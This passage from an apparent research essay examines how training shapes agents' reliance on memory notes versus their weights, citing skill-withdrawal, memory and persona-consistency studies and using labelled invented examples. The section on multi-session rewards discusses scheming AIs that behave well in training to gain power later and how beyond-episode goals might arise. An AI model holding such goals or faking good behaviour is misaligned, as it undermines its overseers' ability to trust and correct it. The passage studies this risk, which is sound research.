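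Such training favours reliance on the notes, because every attempt includes them and the model is never rewarded for managing without them. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), an agent trained this way consulted its structured memory in all 952 question-answering runs the researchers examined. A version that did not maintain a memory as it went along scored 13.3 points lower on average.

In *MemHarness* (2026), reinforcement learning taught an agent to adapt or reject the memories it retrieved instead of relying on them blindly. When the researchers made small factual edits so that a memory no longer fitted the agent's situation, the rejection rate rose from 0.6% to 6.4% in a text game about household chores and from 72.1% to 78.8% in a simulated online shop, so the agent detected the mismatch only some of the time.

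*SKILL0* (2026) has the clearest test of the two predictions. The researchers trained small Qwen models on the household game with up to six files of written advice, one for each type of chore. When all the files stayed in the context throughout training, removing them afterwards lowered the success rate by 12.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on how the researchers selected the files. When they withdrew the files in three stages, from six to three to none, the model did slightly better without them than with them. The order of withdrawal made a large difference, as the table shows for a model with 3 billion weights.

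| Training | Success with advice | Success without advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| Reinforcement learning that never used the advice | not reported | 78.2% |
| Advice withdrawn in stages, files kept at random | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| Advice withdrawn in stages, most helpful files kept longest | 86.3% | 87.9% |

The row with files kept at random shows how a single measurement can mislead. A deletion test after training finds a gap of about 14 points, which suggests that the model depends on its advice. The gap was 6 points before training, so this dependence grew. But success without the advice also rose, from 17.6% to 62.9%, so the model had learned a lot in its weights. A model trained without any advice did better, at 78.2%, so the advice had probably replaced some learning. Training can thus improve the weights and increase reliance on notes at the same time, so the two predictions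 are compatible.

The gap also does not reliably close by itself. *SKILLC* (2026) repeated the *SKILL0* method and measured success with and without the advice throughout training, which amounts to running a deletion test every few steps. Success with the advice stayed well ahead until the schedule took the advice away. The *SKILLC* method has the model attempt each task both with and without the advice, and adjusts credit according to the difference in success. In a simplified version, if the model succeeds 80% of the time with the advice and 50% without it, every attempt with the advice loses 0.3 of credit and every attempt without it gains 0.3. With the *SKILLC* method, the gap shrank steadily and ended slightly below zero. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way reached 90.6% success without advice, against 85.9% for *SKILL0*.

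*SIRI* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a kind of distillation in which a model with access to a bank of skills teaches the same model without it. The model no longer has the bank once training ends. The distillation uses only attempts in which the retrieved skills improved the result. If slow and fast releases earn the same reward, this filter would not pass on a preference for either, and the preference for slow releases would remain only in the note. Ordinary context distillation would copy the preference whether or not it helped.

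Training can also change an agent's memory store without changing its weights. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), researchers trained a consolidator that rewrites an agent's memory between sessions, favouring entries whose removal would affect results and dropping redundant ones. An agent with such a consolidator could become steadier over time with no change in its weights. Stored entries can also be wrong. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the memory of past reflections usually slowed learning, but one model did slightly better on a puzzle game without it, possibly because mistaken early reflections had carried forward.

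### Rewards that cover several sessions

So far the reward has depended on a single task. A developer who wants an agent to learn from experience may instead link several sessions and reward the agent for how the whole series goes. This raises a different concern, that the agent could learn to care about what happens after its current session.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is about AI systems that might behave well in training to gain power later. It uses "beyond-episode goal" for an aim that extends past the episode, which is roughly the period over which training rewards the model. Carlsmith describes several ways such a goal might arise. For example, a model might develop one because pursuing it usually happens to earn reward, or training might push a model directly toward one because a model that wants something later has a reason to score well now. Carlsmith also points out that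 training will act against a beyond-episode goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode.

That penalty depends on where the episode ends. In a simplified form, the return for a choice made in the first of three linked sessions is

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃

where r₁ to r₃ are the rewards in each session and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later sessions count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding assistant can patch the payment page quickly, for rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, or write tests first, for rewards of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. If γ is 0, patching wins by 0.6 to 0.3, and training discourages the tests. If γ is 0.5, the tests win by 0.975 to 0.9. The tests are the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.42. What looked like a sacrifice for the future under one scheme is the rewarded behaviour under the other.

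Developers already train agents on linked episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses a discount factor to credit early choices with later rewards, so the agent explores at first and later uses what it learned. In *MAGE* (2026), an agent plays a series of games against the same opponent and writes reflections after each one. Its reward comes from the last game, so the earlier games matter only for what it learns from them. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent keeps full transcripts of all earlier episodes in its context.

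With these methods, an agent's knowledge of a particular opponent or codebase could stay in its reflections and disappear with them. Its habit of working for the benefit of later sessions could be trained into the weights, because that habit helps in every series. Redwood Research's argument about notes that get copied forward depends on sessions caring about the future, and developers could use linked rewards to train that concern deliberately.

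This falls well short of a goal with no time limit, since the reward depends only on results within the series. Whether a model trained on chains of three sessions would also work for the benefit of a fourth, or a thousandth, seems untested. A researcher could truthfully tell the agent that the current session is the last one that counts, then measure how much effort it still puts into notes for later sessions. If it stopped, its goal would extend only as far as the reward did. If it continued, that would be weak evidence of a broader goal, because the agent might have continued out of habit.

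### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The most direct method is to make consistency the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for models that play human roles, such as a patient talking to a counsellor. Simulated patients with depression tended to become cheerful after a few kind words. The researchers defined three measures, each scored by another language model. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the model's lines that fit the persona in its prompt. Q&A consistency checks whether the answers to questions about the persona, inferred from the conversation so far, still match the prompt. Line-to-line consistency compares the model's lines with one another:

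C = (1/(T−1)) Σ₍t=2…T₎ min₍i<t₎ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Here J is 1 if line rₜ is consistent with the earlier line rᵢ and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a line scores 1 only if it is consistent with everything the model said before.

Line-to-line consistency would be a troubling reward for the coding assistant. In a series of five remarks, the assistant might favour slow releases in the first three, then faster ones in the fourth because the user has shown that customers are leaving. The fourth remark scores 0. So does the fifth, because it must contradict either the fourth remark or the earlier ones. The assistant's score is 0.5, while an assistant that ignored the customers would score 1. Training on this reward would teach the assistant to stick to its opinion or to avoid the subject.

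Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded agreement with the persona prompt rather than with earlier lines. Before training, the models contradicted their own lines less often than they strayed from their prompts, and the judge model's ratings of agreement with the prompt matched human ratings well. Reinforcement learning raised a Llama model's consistency with its prompt by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% in teaching and 37.6% in counselling, and the gains lasted in longer conversations. The researchers acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of mind, and they leave consistency across sessions to future work.

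These gains fit the reliance prediction. The training covered many personas, so it could not make the model consistently anxious or cheerful, only better at staying in whatever character the prompt described. Without a persona in the prompt, there would be no reason to expect any particular character to remain. The same should apply when a company trains a model on records pooled from thousands of users, with the notes left in. One user's notes may call for slow releases and another's for weekly ones, so the model would mainly learn to follow the notes. If all the records come from one agent with one memory store, the preference is the same every time, so the weights could absorb it, especially if the developer removed the notes from the records.

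### A deletion test before and after training

A researcher could test which prediction holds for an agent by measuring its agreement rates and its borrowed share, B (the part of its agreement that depends on the store), before and after training. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Agreement with store | Agreement with empty store | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 0.37 |
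| After, if the weights absorbed the preference | 96% | 94% | 0.02 |
| After, if only reliance grew | 99% | 60% | 0.39 |
| After, if reliance replaced a leaning in the weights | 99% | 50% | 0.49 |

The column for the empty store matters most, because B can rise either when the agent follows its notes more closely or when its weights have lost a tendency. Deleting the file later would have different effects in the two cases.

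The comparison also needs a control, because training might make any model more cautious about releases, whatever was in its notes. A researcher could give two copies of the same model opposite notes, have both do the same work, and then train each on its own records. If both memory stores are then emptied, any reliable difference between the trained copies must have come through the records. The researcher could run the experiment once with the notes left in the training text and once with them cut out. If Tan and colleagues' explanation applies, the difference should be larger when the notes are cut out.

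Some questions should mention release policy by name, in case the preference is in the weights but ordinary questions do not bring it out. Some should also cover cases the note does not mention, because the model might have learned only a phrase.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on an agent's own goals. The published results concern skills, facts, system prompts, assigned personas and users' preferences, and most come from open models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Cost probably isn't the main obstacle, since Dennis and colleagues designed their overnight training to run on a single consumer graphics processor.
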